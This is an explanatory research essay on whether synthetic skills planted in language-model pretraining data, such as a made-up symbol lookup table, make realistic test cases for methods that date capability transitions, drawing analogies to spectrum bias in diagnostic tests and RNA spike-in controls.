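# Are planted synthetic skills too separable to be realistic positive controls?

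## How planted skills are used to test methods that detect training stages

A planted skill is an ability that a neural network can learn only from data that researchers added to its training set. Researchers can use planted skills to test stage detectors, which are methods for identifying when a model gained an ability, or is about to gain one, from a training run's saved states and statistics. In ordinary training, nobody knows the true dates of these gains, so nobody can check whether a detector is right. Researchers choose at least one date themselves when they plant a skill.

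### Pretraining and transitions

Pretraining is the first and longest phase of building a language model. Developers split a very large body of text into tokens (words, pieces of words, or single characters) and train the model to predict each token from the ones before it. The loss measures how badly the model predicts. A token's loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, and the total loss is the average over all tokens. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. A model that gives 64 options equal probability has a loss of ln 64, or about 4.16 nats, while one that gives the right option a probability of 90% has a loss of about 0.11 nats.

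At each training step, the model processes a batch of text. The training program then computes the gradient, which gives the direction in parameter space along which the loss rises fastest, and moves the parameters slightly in the opposite direction. It periodically saves a copy of all the parameters, called a checkpoint. Pythia, a family of open models from the research group EleutherAI, has 154 checkpoints per run, covering the initial state, steps 1, 2, 4 and so on up to 512, and every 1,000 steps from step 1,000 to step 143,000. The Allen Institute for AI published 267 checkpoints for its OLMo-2 1B model, according to *Semantic Alignment of AI Models* (2026).

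A transition is a comparatively fast gain in some ability, and a natural transition is one that happens on ordinary data with nothing planted. Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, followed small tasks, such as continuing a repeated string of numbers, through Pythia models of 14 to 410 million parameters. The probability of the correct token stayed very low for a long stretch and then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Smooth Scaling Laws Hide Stepwise Token Learning*, found much the same pattern for individual tokens in a model with 1.5 billion parameters. The loss on a token typically stayed on a plateau, fell over a short interval and settled on a lower plateau. The total loss falls smoothly because different tokens drop at different times.

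### A planted lookup task

Suppose a team wants to plant a skill in a training run like Pythia's, with 143,000 steps of about two million tokens each. The team adds 64 made-up symbols to the model's vocabulary and makes a table that pairs each symbol with another. Each planted line contains eight randomly chosen symbols, a colon, their partners in the same order, and a line break. The symbols don't appear in the ordinary text, so the model can learn the table only from planted lines. Starting at step 20,000, the team makes planted lines 0.1% of the tokens, a share called the dose.

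A 0.1% share of two million tokens is 2,000 tokens, or about 110 lines, per step. Each entry in the table appears about 14 times per step, and about 14,000 times between checkpoints 1,000 steps apart. The model could easily learn the whole table from scratch between two checkpoints, so the team would want to save more often than Pythia's developers did.

### What the detectors measure

The detector that needs the least compute watches the total loss for a change point, a step at which the statistics of a series shift. CUSUM, a method from 1950s quality control, keeps a running sum of how far each new value departs from its expected level and signals a change when the sum passes a threshold. The lookup task would be hard to detect from the total loss. Once the model has learned to expect one of the 64 symbols, its loss is about 4.16 nats on every answer until it learns the table. Answers make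 up 8 of the 18 tokens in a planted line, and planted tokens are one in a thousand, so learning the entire table lowers the total loss by less than 0.002 nats. The detector would have to find that drop in a curve that is already falling and varies from batch to batch. Researchers therefore often apply the same statistics to a narrower measure than total loss. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) uses CUSUM and a software package called ruptures on the gap between a model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) on grammatical and on ungrammatical sentences. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, split the loss by example and by direction of movement in parameter space, then grouped the examples whose losses changed together.

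Max Hennick and Guillaume Corlouer, in *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning* (2026), also look for losses that move together, but they want a warning before the ability arrives. Their method starts from a fixed set of probe examples. At regular intervals during training it records the loss $\ell_i$ on each example $i$, and over a sliding window of steps it computes the covariance of every pair:

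$$C_{ij} = \mathrm{Cov}(\ell_i, \ell_j)$$

The eigenvalues of this matrix measure the strength of each separate pattern of joint movement in the losses. While the losses fluctuate independently, the eigenvalues are roughly equal. When an ability begins to form, the losses on examples that depend on it start to fluctuate together, one eigenvalue outgrows the rest, and the variance of the eigenvalues rises. Hennick and Corlouer call this variance the spectral heat capacity. It may give early warning because the optimizer has to find a direction that helps a whole group of examples before it can move far in that direction. The method takes little compute because it needs only the losses on the probe set, but it depends heavily on which examples are in that set. If the probes are all ordinary text, none of their losses depends on the lookup table, so the matrix should show no sign of it.

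Hennick and Corlouer tested the method on four kinds of known transition, including grokking, in which a small network suddenly generalizes long after it has memorized its training data. Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, objects that they report neither a lead time nor a false-alarm rate. The false-alarm rate matters because a signal that rises near a transition might also rise in many places where no transition occurs.

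A more mathematical detector comes from singular learning theory, a branch of Bayesian statistics. Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated a quantity called the local learning coefficient at many points in training. Take a parameter setting $w^*$ at a local minimum of the loss, and consider all nearby settings whose loss is at most $\epsilon$ higher. As $\epsilon$ shrinks, the volume of that region shrinks too, approximately as

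$$V(\epsilon) \approx c\,\epsilon^{\lambda}$$

apart from a logarithmic factor. The exponent $\lambda$ is the coefficient: halving $\epsilon$ divides the volume by about $2^\lambda$. A low value means that there are many ways to alter the parameters without hurting the loss, which is one sense in which a solution can be simple. Nobody can compute the volume directly for a real network, so a sampler wanders around the checkpoint, tethered to it, and the estimate comes from how much the loss rises on average:

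$$\hat\lambda = n\beta\,\big(\mathbb{E}[\ell_n(w)] - \ell_n(w^*)\big)$$

Here $n$ is the number of data samples, $\ell_n$ is the loss on them, and $\beta$ controls how strongly sampling is weighted toward low loss.

Hoogland and colleagues plotted the estimate over training, treated its plateaus as boundaries between stages, and found five stages in a language model with about 3 million parameters. The model learned which token tends to follow which until step 900, then common short phrases until step 6,500. Induction heads, components that let a model continue a pattern from earlier in the same text, formed over the next two stages, which ended at step 17,000. They found no matching change for the last stage. They expect the curve to show only fairly large changes, and 64 table entries in a big model may well be too small to show. They note that later work computes the coefficient on chosen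 kinds of data, so a team could compute it on the planted lines.

The remaining family of detectors compares activations, the numbers a network produces internally as it processes an input. Researchers run the same inputs through two checkpoints and measure how similar the activations are. A sharp fall in similarity between neighbouring checkpoints suggests that the model has reorganized internally. *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025) uses this similarity in the middle layers, together with task accuracy, to identify the critical checkpoints of Pythia-1B and two other models. *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training* (2025) instead summarizes the overall shape of the activations at each checkpoint and finds three broad phases.

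Such measures may miss a skill that appears late in training. According to *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026), the local arrangement of Pythia's activations (roughly, which inputs lie close to which) has largely settled after 5,000 steps, while the global shape takes about a quarter of training to settle. Step 20,000 falls between the two. By then, a local measure on ordinary inputs would have little change left to detect, so the team would again have to feed in planted lines to have much chance of seeing anything.

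### Why an ordinary run has no answer key

These methods are hard to check on an ordinary training run because nobody has a list of what the model learned and when. Hoogland and colleagues located their stages first and then looked for changes in structure or behaviour to match them. Their unexplained fifth stage may correspond to nothing of interest, or the model may have changed in a way that nobody thought to measure, and there is no way to tell which from the run alone.

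Researchers test repeatedly on a few well-documented natural transitions, above all the formation of induction heads. This gives them less evidence than the number of public models suggests. Howe examined five Pythia runs and found that all of them formed induction heads at the same point, about 2.1 billion tokens into training, so the five runs effectively provided only one transition time to test against.

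Synthetic data can reveal failures that monitoring methods miss, because the correct answers are known. In *Improving Signals, Declining Encoder*, Kakati (2026) trained small image encoders, networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers, on pictures generated from three known factors. Kakati could therefore measure at every checkpoint how well a simple readout recovered those factors. In nine of ten runs at the default settings, the readout abruptly got worse and never returned to its peak, while the training loss kept falling and most of the eleven monitoring signals kept improving. Even the best pairing of a signal with a change-point method, chosen with hindsight, raised an alarm within ten epochs (passes through the training data) of the onset in only 9 of 26 declines. On natural images, where the factors are not known, those runs would probably have looked healthy. Kakati studied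 the loss of an ability in small image models, so the figure of 9 in 26 does not carry over to gains in language models.

Planting applies the same idea to an otherwise ordinary language-model run. Research on how models learn facts already uses invented material for similar reasons. *How do language models learn facts?* (2025) uses biographies of made-up people, each with six attributes such as a birthplace and an employer, because no fact can be inferred from another and the experimenters control how often each one appears. Planted skills can also share a run. *Train Once, Answer All* (2025) argues for combining many experiments in one pretraining run, provided that each changes little of the data and no two target similar behaviour.

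### Exposure onset and acquisition onset

The team knows in advance that the lookup task's exposure onset, the step at which planted data first appears, is step 20,000. It has to measure the acquisition onset, the step at which the model first passes a fixed test of the skill. The test should use held-out lines, which are strings of eight symbols that never occur in training, so that a model cannot pass by reciting memorized lines. There are about 280 trillion possible strings, so unused ones are easy to find. Guessing among the 64 symbols gets about 1.6% of answers right.

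The gap between the two dates can be long, and the model may never acquire the skill. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) describes small language models trained on natural text mixed with a synthetic comparison task. When the task made up 1% of the data, the correct algorithm emerged within the first 1,000 steps. At 0.01% it never emerged, and the models relied on a bias towards one position in the question. The lookup task makes up 0.1% of the data, which is between those two levels, and it is a different task, so the team cannot predict from these results whether the model will learn it and has to test for that directly.

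The team also can't safely date a skill in one run by the step at which it appeared in a sister run. Baherwani and colleagues compared ten Pythia runs at each model size, differing in their random starting point, and found that the same ability appeared at widely different steps and, in some of the smaller models, not at all. Howe trained 30 small models with identical settings and found a narrower range, from step 5,650 to 7,400. Wang and colleagues found that the loss on a given token fell at nearly the same time in independent runs. How much chance matters seems to depend on the ability and the model, which is a reason to run the held-out test in every planted run.

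"Onset" needs a definition even when the test results are available. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) lists two from earlier work: the steepest point of the curve and the first crossing of a threshold. It adds a third, the first bend between straight segments fitted to the curve. Suppose accuracy on the lookup task is still at chance at step 21,000, reaches 25% at 22,000 and 65% at 23,000, and levels off at 90% at 24,000. A detector raises its alarm at step 21,500.

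| Definition of onset | Date of onset | The alarm is |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure | step 20,000 | 1,500 steps late |
| First bend in the accuracy curve | about step 21,200 | 300 steps late |
| Steepest rise | between steps 22,000 and 23,000 | 500 to 1,500 steps early |
| Accuracy passes 50% | about step 22,600 | 1,100 steps early |

The same alarm counts as a late detection or a useful forecast depending on which row's definition of the event is used, so the team should fix that definition before it looks at any detector. Howe recommends an absolute threshold. An earlier rule, which dated the event to when a run reached a fraction of its maximum, had failed twice, once because a single outlier late in training distorted the maximum.

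Exposure onset is still useful for identifying false alarms. The model cannot have begun to learn the table before step 20,000, so any earlier alarm about the lookup task must be false. An alarm at step 20,050 is also suspect. By then the model has seen the symbols and may have begun to predict them, so the detector may be responding to unfamiliar data before the model has learned the table.

### Positive and negative controls

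A positive control is a case where the experimenter already knows the effect is present, used to check that a method can find it. The planted run becomes a positive control only after the model passes the held-out test. If the model never learns the table, a detector that finds nothing has not missed anything.

A negative control is a case where the experimenter knows the effect is absent, and it is used to count false alarms. The obvious choice is the same training run without the planted lines. This works for a detector that identifies which ability was learned. A detector that only flags transitions is harder to score, because the unplanted run still contains natural transitions and an alarm might be correct. A stricter control, called a sham insertion, keeps the planted symbols but scrambles the answers so that there is nothing to learn.

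Howe's experiments show how much the choice of negative controls can change the verdict on a detector. One of Howe's alarm rules was based on an attention pattern that normally forms shortly before induction heads do. The rule never fired in ten runs on data without repetition, which gave induction heads nothing to learn from. Howe then altered the artificial training language so that the same pattern was useful for another purpose, and the rule fired in all ten runs in which induction heads could not form. A combined rule, which also required early signs of the behaviour itself, raised no false alarms in any of Howe's 33 negative runs. This is a good result, but a detector with a true false-alarm rate of 9% would still raise no false alarms in 33 runs about one time in twenty.

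Even with good controls of both kinds, one could object that the lookup task is too unlike a natural ability. Its symbols appear nowhere else, its structure has little in common with the rest of the data, and every question has one correct answer in a fixed format. A natural ability is learned from scattered, noisy evidence and shares many of its mechanisms with other abilities. On this view, finding the lookup table is very weak evidence that a detector could find a natural transition.

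## What "too separable" means and when it spoils a control

The objection to planted skills has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Planted skills are more separable than natural ones, meaning that their learning signal is easier to tell apart from everything else the model is learning.
2. Stage detectors find highly separable skills more often than less separable ones.
3. Therefore a detector's hit rate on planted skills overstates its hit rate on natural ones.

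Both premises have to be true of the same detector. Take a set of skills, and write $f(s)$ for the share of them that have separability $s$ and $p(s)$ for the probability that the detector finds a skill at that level. The expected hit rate on the set is

$$H = \sum_s f(s)\,p(s)$$

Suppose a detector finds 40% of skills with low separability, 80% of those with medium separability and all of those with high separability. If 90% of planted skills have high separability and the rest have medium, the detector finds 98% of them. If 60% of natural abilities have low separability, 30% medium and 10% high, it finds only 58% of those. A detector that found 95% of skills at every level of separability would find 95% of both sets, however artificial the planted skills looked.

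Premise 1 needs a measurement that researchers can make on both planted skills and natural transitions, such as how strongly the losses on relevant examples move together, or how far the gradients from planted and ordinary text overlap. Listing the ways planted text looks odd to a human reader isn't enough, because the detector may not respond to any of them. Using induction heads as the only natural transition would probably understate the gap between planted and natural cases, since researchers know about induction heads partly because their arrival is so conspicuous.

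To test premise 2, a team could plant several versions of one skill that differ only in separability. One version of the lookup table might use made-up symbols, another might use rare English words, and a third might scatter the pairs through ordinary sentences. If the detector's hit rate stayed the same across versions, the objection would fail for that detector, at least over the range of separability tested.

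The direct test of the conclusion compares hit rates on planted skills with hit rates on natural transitions dated without the detector. Very few such dates exist, which is why researchers plant skills. A team could instead estimate $p(s)$ from planted skills and $f(s)$ from natural ones, then combine them. This works only if some planted skills are as hard to separate as the natural ones. Otherwise the team has no data on $p(s)$ at the values of $s$ that matter most.

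### The same skill can be obvious to one detector and invisible to another

How separable the lookup task is depends on which numbers a detector uses, because the task affects some numbers far more than others. People who call the task "too separable" are usually thinking of how different it looks from the surrounding text.

Learning the table cuts the loss on each answer by 97% but lowers the total loss by only about 0.0018 nats. Even if every planted token were an answer, the total would fall by just 0.004 nats.

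The lookup task is barely separable for a detector based on total loss. Each Pythia batch holds 1,024 sequences of about 2,000 tokens. If the average loss per sequence has a standard deviation of 0.5 nats, the batch average has a standard deviation of $0.5/\sqrt{1024}$, or about 0.016 nats, nearly nine times the drop that the detector has to find. Averaging 600 steps on each side of the transition would make the drop about twice its standard error, if the detector could accurately subtract the fall in the loss on ordinary text.

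Now consider Hennick and Corlouer's method, which looks for probe examples whose losses fluctuate together. Scale the losses so that each has a variance of 1. If $m$ of the probes have a correlation of $\rho$ with one another and none with the remaining probes, the covariance matrix has an eigenvalue of

$$\lambda_{\max} = 1 + (m-1)\rho$$

Planted lines all come from one template and draw on one table, so an update that helps with one line tends to help with the others. With 20 planted lines among 200 probes and a correlation of 0.9, the eigenvalue is 18.1. Twenty examples of a natural ability might also depend on many other things and have a correlation of only 0.05, which gives an eigenvalue of 1.95. According to random matrix theory, 200 unrelated losses recorded over 200 steps would produce eigenvalues between 0 and about 4 by chance. The planted skill's eigenvalue is far above that range,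 but the natural ability's falls within it and would be hard to distinguish from noise.

The correlations of 0.9 and 0.05 are guesses for illustration, but a team that runs this detector already records the losses it needs to calculate the real ones. The planted skill also has an advantage unrelated to its statistics, because the team knew what it had planted and could put 20 planted lines in the probe set. Nobody would know which examples to include for an unexpected ability.

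*Feature Lottery?* (2026) gives a small example of two statistics responding differently to the same change. It switched a partly trained image model to very small batches. After 25 batches, the training loss differed from that of an undisturbed run by 0.060, which was within the normal variation between batches, but the paper's own indicator already differed by 0.50 on a logarithmic scale. With only one run per condition, some of that gap may be luck.

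Better evidence comes from Kangaslahti and colleagues, who trained a model with 9 million parameters to add three-digit numbers. When they grouped the output digits by the shape of their loss curves, the groups largely matched the digit's position in the answer rather than whether it needed a carry (a 1 added from the previous column). In the best group, 51% of the examples involved a carry, which is not much better than chance because roughly half of random additions carry at a given column. When they split each loss into the parts due to different directions of movement in parameter space, 97% of the examples in the best group involved a carry.

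Carrying was therefore hard for one method to find and easy for another, in the same model and on the same data. It was hard to find because each digit's loss also depends on ordinary addition, which the model learns at a different time. The answers in the lookup task depend on little besides the table, so the simpler method would probably find the lookup skill. A team that tested both methods only on lookup tables might conclude that they were equally good.

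Contrary to the objection, a planted skill can be harder to detect than a natural one. The formation of induction heads, the best-known natural transition, causes a visible drop in the total loss, while the lookup task barely changes it. A test based on the lookup task would therefore understate what a detector that uses total loss can do.

### Passing an easy test and failing one

Suppose the lookup task really is easy for a given detector and the model has passed the held-out test. If the detector still raises no alarm, that is strong evidence against it. If it can't find a skill with one template, one table and a large, coordinated change in loss, we have little reason to expect it to find a fainter, messier one.

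A success is much weaker evidence. Suppose a team plants 20 skills and the detector finds all of them. If its true sensitivity (the share of transitions it finds) were $q$, the chance of 20 successes in 20 attempts would be $q^{20}$. That chance drops below 5% when $q$ is less than

$$0.05^{1/20} \approx 0.86$$

so the one-sided 95% lower bound on sensitivity is 86%. Raising the bound to 95% would take 59 successes without a miss. But the bound covers only skills like the ones the team planted. It would still be 86% if the detector missed every natural transition in the run.

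The calculation also assumes 20 independent chances to fail. Twenty lookup tables with different symbols, all in the same training run, are closer to a single skill planted 20 times. Ten skills of different kinds spread over several runs would give a lower bound of only 74%, but the team would learn more from them.

Failures to detect a planted skill also need careful interpretation. If a detector based on total loss misses the lookup table, we learn only that it can't find a change of 0.0018 nats. That test is arguably irrelevant if the detector was built to find changes as large as those induction heads produce. Before rejecting a detector for missing a planted skill, a team should check that the skill was easy to detect by the measure the detector uses.

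### Spectrum bias in medical tests

Medical researchers have dealt with a very similar problem for decades. In *Problems of spectrum and bias in evaluating the efficacy of diagnostic tests*, Ransohoff and Feinstein (1978) asked why so many diagnostic tests had looked promising at first but proved worthless. One cause was that investigators had tried the tests on too narrow a range of sick and healthy people, which can make a test look better than it is, both at confirming a disease and at ruling it out. Their examples were carcinoembryonic antigen, a blood marker for bowel cancer, and the nitro-blue tetrazolium test for bacterial infection.

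*The spectrum effect in tests for risk prediction, screening, and diagnosis* (Usher-Smith, Sharp and Griffin, 2016) explains how a study can overstate a test's accuracy. Many diseases are defined by a cut-off on a continuous scale, such as a blood glucose level of 7.0 for diabetes. Measurement error changes the diagnosis mostly for people close to the cut-off. A study that recruits very sick patients and very healthy controls has few such people, so the test makes few mistakes.

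They simulated this with two populations in which 20% of people had the disease. In one, the true values followed a single bell curve, and the test correctly identified 85% of the sick people and 95% of the healthy ones. In the other, the sick and the healthy formed two well-separated groups, and the figures rose to 98% and 99%. The populations differed only in how many people were near the cut-off.

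Their other example is a doctor who finds two reports on the same test for bacterial infection. The first compared patients from a hospital's ear, nose and throat clinic with controls from its orthopaedic clinic, and gave 97% for both sensitivity and specificity (the share of healthy people the test clears). The second tested the general population and gave 72% and 92%. If 10% of the doctor's patients have a bacterial infection, a positive result means a 78% chance of infection by the first report's figures and 50% by the second's.

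A test that uses planted runs as cases and untouched runs as controls closely resembles that hospital study. The team selects the cases separately from the controls and knows its cases are clear-cut because it made them that way. UCSF's *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, a teaching text, warns that this kind of sampling tends to produce a "clinically unrealistic spectrum" of disease and of health. Unrealistic controls can be as damaging as unrealistic cases. Howe's first negative runs, on which the attention-pattern rule looked faultless, were the equivalent of healthy volunteers.

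The second cause of false optimism in Ransohoff and Feinstein's review was that people did not always interpret the test and establish the diagnosis independently. The same can happen with planted skills. A team that knows it started planting at step 20,000 can try several window lengths, probe sets and thresholds until an alarm appears at a convenient step. This would inflate the results even if the planted skill were perfectly realistic. The team can avoid it by having someone who doesn't know the starting step choose those settings.

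Evidence from real tests suggests that spectrum effects can be large, though their size varies. *Spectrum bias in the evaluation of diagnostic tests* (1992) followed 366 consecutive adults whose doctors had ordered a urine test to check for a urinary infection. Before the dipstick test, each doctor recorded the symptoms and estimated the probability of infection. Among the 107 patients whom doctors thought more likely than not to be infected, the dipstick found 92% of infections. Among the other 259, it found 56%. The second figure is very imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval from 3% to 79%, but the whole interval lies below the first group's, which starts at 82%.

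*Evidence of bias and variation in diagnostic accuracy studies* (2006) looked for the effect across 487 studies by comparing their diagnostic odds ratios (the odds of a positive result in sick people divided by the odds in healthy people). Studies that used severe cases and healthy controls had ratios 4.9 times as high as other studies, the largest effect of any design flaw it examined. But the confidence interval runs from 0.6 to 37.3, so the data are also compatible with no effect.

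Unrealistic cases or controls sometimes make no visible difference. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled nine studies of a genetic test, four of which used control patients not suspected of having the disease. Leaving out those four hardly changed the pooled accuracy. But only five studies remained, and the interval for sensitivity ran from 59% to 92%, so a moderate effect could have gone unnoticed.

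These results make the objection to planted skills plausible, but they don't show how large the problem is for any particular detector. The dipstick study suggests reporting the hit rate separately for easy and hard cases. A team could do the same with 20 planted skills of varying separability. If the detector found all ten of the easiest skills and four of the ten hardest, reporting both rates would be more useful than reporting an overall rate of 70%.

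### Spiked samples and commutability

Laboratories often add a known amount of a substance to a sample to check that their instruments measure it correctly. This resembles planting a skill more closely than a diagnostic study does, because the laboratory creates the positive case itself. The risk is that the added substance behaves differently from the natural one.

Laboratory scientists call a reference material commutable if the results of two measurement procedures have the same relationship for that material as for natural samples. Suppose procedures A and B agree on blood from patients, but B reads 20% lower than A on a spiked sample. The spiked sample is then not commutable for A and B, and recalibrating B to match A on it would make B's results wrong for patients.

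Synthetic RNA is a well-developed example. Cells copy active genes into RNA, and researchers count the copies by sequencing them to measure how active each gene is. *Nanopore direct RNA sequencing and the epitranscriptome* explains that the sensitivity of methods is hard to compare across biological data sets because the data sets differ in so many ways. Researchers therefore add RNA whose sequence and concentration they already know. The External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) developed a standard set of 92 such molecules.

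The set is designed more carefully than most planted skills. *Reference Materials for Improving Reliability of Multiomics Profiling* describes four groups of 23 molecules, which laboratories can buy in two mixtures that contain the groups in different proportions. The first group is four times as abundant in one mixture as in the other, and the ratios for the remaining groups are 1:2, 1:1.5 and 1:1. A method for finding differences between samples should detect the fourfold change easily but may have difficulty detecting the 1:1.5 change. Any difference it reports in the 1:1 group is a false positive. The set therefore contains easy cases, hard cases and negative controls. *Evaluation of the External RNA Controls Consortium (ERCC) reference material* (Pine, Munro and colleagues, 2016) describes how the consortium assessed candidate controls in a similar way, using four pools with known differences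 between them and a wide range of abundance.

The consortium also tried to make the molecules realistic by matching them to natural RNA in length and GC content (the share of the chemical letters G and C in the sequence), according to *The impact of amplification on differential expression analyses by RNA-seq*. But *Biological controls for standardization and interpretation of adaptive immune receptor repertoire profiling* notes that the set covers only a limited range of both.

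Matching a few features is enough only if the method under test doesn't respond to the others. RNA made in a test tube normally lacks the chemical modifications that cells add, so unmodified spike-ins could be a good control for counting molecules but a poor one for a method sensitive to those modifications. Laboratories also usually add spike-ins after extracting the natural RNA, so the controls can't reveal a fault in the extraction. Similarly, a team might match a planted skill to natural text in word frequency and sentence length, but that would be of little use if the detector responds to gradient overlap.

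Dose matters too, and spike-ins can fail by accident. In *Single-cell RNA-Seq resolves cellular complexity in sensory organs*, spike-ins diluted 1:40,000 were detectable in one of four batches of cells, while spike-ins at twice that concentration were detectable in all five batches that received them. In one of those five, the spike-ins appeared to have degraded, probably because someone had diluted them too early. A team that relied on its notes of what it had added, without checking the spike-ins themselves, might have blamed the sequencing method.

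A commutability test doesn't require the true value of a natural sample, because it compares two procedures with each other. This is useful for stage detectors, since researchers don't know the true dates of natural transitions. Suppose detectors A and B both raise alarms for a series of natural transitions, and B's alarm usually comes 300 to 500 steps after A's. If B is also about 400 steps behind A on planted skills, those skills are behaving like natural ones for this pair. If B is 3,000 steps behind, or never fires, at least one of the detectors is responding to something that differs between planted and natural skills. The comparison has two weaknesses. Someone has to decide which alarms refer to the same transition, and two detectors that both benefit from the planted skill's separability could agree with each other perfectly.

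### Using planted skills only to reject detectors

Someone who defends planted skills can accept all of this and reply that a control with a limited purpose doesn't need to be realistic. A smoke alarm that stays silent when someone holds burning paper under it is broken, even though house fires don't usually start that way. On this view, researchers should use planted skills only to rule out detectors that don't work.

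The reply is sound, but an easy test may not rule out many bad detectors. Suppose that 10 of 100 candidate detectors would work on natural transitions, and that the planted skill is so easy to detect that 99% of these good detectors find it and so do 80% of the bad ones. About 82 candidates pass, and only 10 of them are good. The test has removed 18 bad detectors and almost no good ones, which is useful, but a detector that passes still has only a 12% chance of being good.

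Now suppose the researchers plant a less separable skill, which 90% of the good detectors find and 20% of the bad ones. This time 27 candidates pass and 9 of them are good, or one in three. The harder test rejects one more good detector than the easier test did, and 72 more bad ones. So realism is useful even to someone who only wants to reject detectors, provided that the less separable skill lowers the bad detectors' pass rate more than the good ones'.

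The defence also depends on researchers using planted skills only for this limited job. Once they have planted runs with known dates, they'll be tempted to use them to choose thresholds, compare average warning times and pick the best of several detectors. These uses are justified only if what works best on planted skills also works best on natural ones. Repeated testing creates the same problem more slowly. If a team adjusts a detector every time it misses a lookup table, the detector will eventually become very good at finding lookup tables, and passing the test again will provide almost no evidence about how it performs on natural transitions.

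## Novel tokens: why unseen symbols make a planted skill stand out

The 64 made-up symbols are the most visibly artificial part of the lookup task. They are novel tokens, meaning vocabulary items that appear only in the planted data. Introducing them changes a model's loss and weights in ways unrelated to the table, and a detector may respond to those changes.

### What training does to a token that never appears

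A language model has two sets of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. The input embedding is the vector that enters the first layer when the token appears in the text. The output weights determine the probability the model assigns to the token coming next.

The input embeddings of the 64 symbols receive no gradient before step 20,000, because an embedding affects the loss only when its token is in the text. They keep their random starting values, except that many optimizers apply weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. At a constant learning rate of 0.0003 and a weight decay of 0.1, they would shrink to about 55% of their original size by step 20,000.

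The output weights do receive a gradient. If $u_v$ is the vector of output weights for token $v$ and $h$ is the final layer's output at some position, the gradient of the loss there is

$$\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial u_v} = (p_v - y_v)\,h$$

where $p_v$ is the probability the model gives the token, and $y_v$ is 1 if the token really comes next and 0 otherwise. For a novel token $y_v$ is always 0 in ordinary text, so every position pushes its weights in a direction that makes it less likely. All 64 symbols get nearly the same push.

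Under plain gradient descent the push would fade as $p_v$ fell. Most developers use Adam or a close relative, which moves each weight by

$$-\eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}+\epsilon}$$

where $\eta$ is the learning rate, $m$ is a running average of the gradient and $v$ is a running average of its square. Because of the division, a weight with a tiny but consistent gradient moves about as far as one with a large gradient, until the gradient is as small as $\epsilon$, which is often $10^{-8}$. The probability of a novel token might therefore fall to somewhere near $10^{-8}$. At that level the loss on the token is 18.4 nats.

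When the planted lines arrive at step 20,000, the gradients on the correct symbols reverse and become far larger. The input embeddings also get their first gradients, while both of Adam's averages for them, $m$ and $v$, are still zero. If $m$ keeps 90% of its old value at each step, $v$ keeps 99.9%, and the new gradient stays constant, the first move is 3.2 times the learning rate, and the moves peak at 6.6 times after about a dozen steps. A weight whose gradient is pure noise typically moves only 0.23 times the learning rate. But the effect depends heavily on the settings. If $v$ keeps 95% of its old value, a common choice for language models, the peak is only 1.1 times the learning rate.

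### Alarms before the model has learned the table

The model first has to learn that planted lines contain these symbols. If the loss on each symbol starts at 18.4 nats, learning this lowers it by 14.2 nats, to the 4.16 nats expected from guessing evenly among the symbols. Symbols make up 16 of the 18 tokens in a planted line, so the total loss falls by about 0.013 nats, seven times the drop from learning the table. A detector that needed 600 steps on each side to find the drop from learning the table would need only about a dozen to find this one.

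The other detectors have a similar problem. If the probe set in Hennick and Corlouer's method includes planted lines, the losses on those lines all drop together as the model learns to predict the symbols, and one eigenvalue jumps. Activations on planted lines change between checkpoints simply because the input embeddings have moved. The local learning coefficient can change even sooner if a team computes it on the current training mix, since the mix itself changes at step 20,000.

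Some delay is normal even for familiar text. In *Train Once, Answer All*, the loss on a batch of ordinary text was lowest about 25 steps after the model trained on it, possibly because the optimizer's momentum kept moving the weights in the same direction. A response that peaks a few dozen steps after exposure may therefore reflect the optimizer rather than a stage of learning.

A sham insertion with scrambled answers would reproduce nearly all of these effects. If a detector triggers at the same step in the sham and real runs, it is detecting the new vocabulary. A team could also plant scrambled lines from the first step and switch to the real table at step 20,000. By then the symbols would have well-trained embeddings, so only the table would be new.

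### Evidence from canaries

Privacy researchers have measured how much novel tokens stand out. They insert strings called canaries into training data and later check whether the model has memorized them. In *Privacy Auditing of Large Language Models*, Panda, Tang and colleagues (2025) tried to make canaries easier to detect by "selecting more separable data". Separability helps auditors because they want to test the worst case, but a team building a realistic positive control wants to avoid it.

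They fine-tuned ten models on short conversations, adding a one-token secret to the end of each canary. They then tried to identify the canaries each model had seen from the loss alone, using a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of unseen ones. Results for four of the models show how much the type of token matters:

| Model | Random token | Rare token | New token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 1.2% | 22.4% | 60.8% |
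| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 4.2% | 15.0% | 49.6% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 40.6% | 49.2% | 43.0% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 44.2% | 49.6% | 28.2% |

New tokens were easier to detect than random ones in nine of the ten models, which Panda and colleagues attribute to the new tokens' embedding rows never having received a gradient. A low learning rate may partly explain the exception, Llama-3.2-1B. Raising the rate from 0.00002 to 0.00005 increased detection of new tokens from 28.2% to 54.6%.

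These figures come from training and scoring on the secret token only. New tokens were much harder to detect when training and scoring covered the whole sequence, as in pretraining. Their detection rate was 28.2% for Pythia-1.4B, against 3.6% for random tokens, but only 0.8% to 2.4% for the GPT-2 models and Llama, close to the 1% expected from guessing. The loss on the rest of the conversation varies a lot and can hide the effect of one token. This is less of a problem for lookup lines, because nearly every token in them is a symbol.

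The ranking also holds in pretraining. *Train Once, Answer All* planted canaries in the training data of a 1.5-billion-parameter model, using 4,000 conversations for each combination of token type, length and number of repetitions. Rare tokens were the easiest to detect, followed by tokens the model assigned low probability, then random ones. Showing each rare-token canary 16 times instead of once doubled the measured leakage. The other two types leaked substantially only at 16 repetitions. Because even the rare tokens weren't entirely new, the experiment supports the general trend but doesn't test untrained embeddings.

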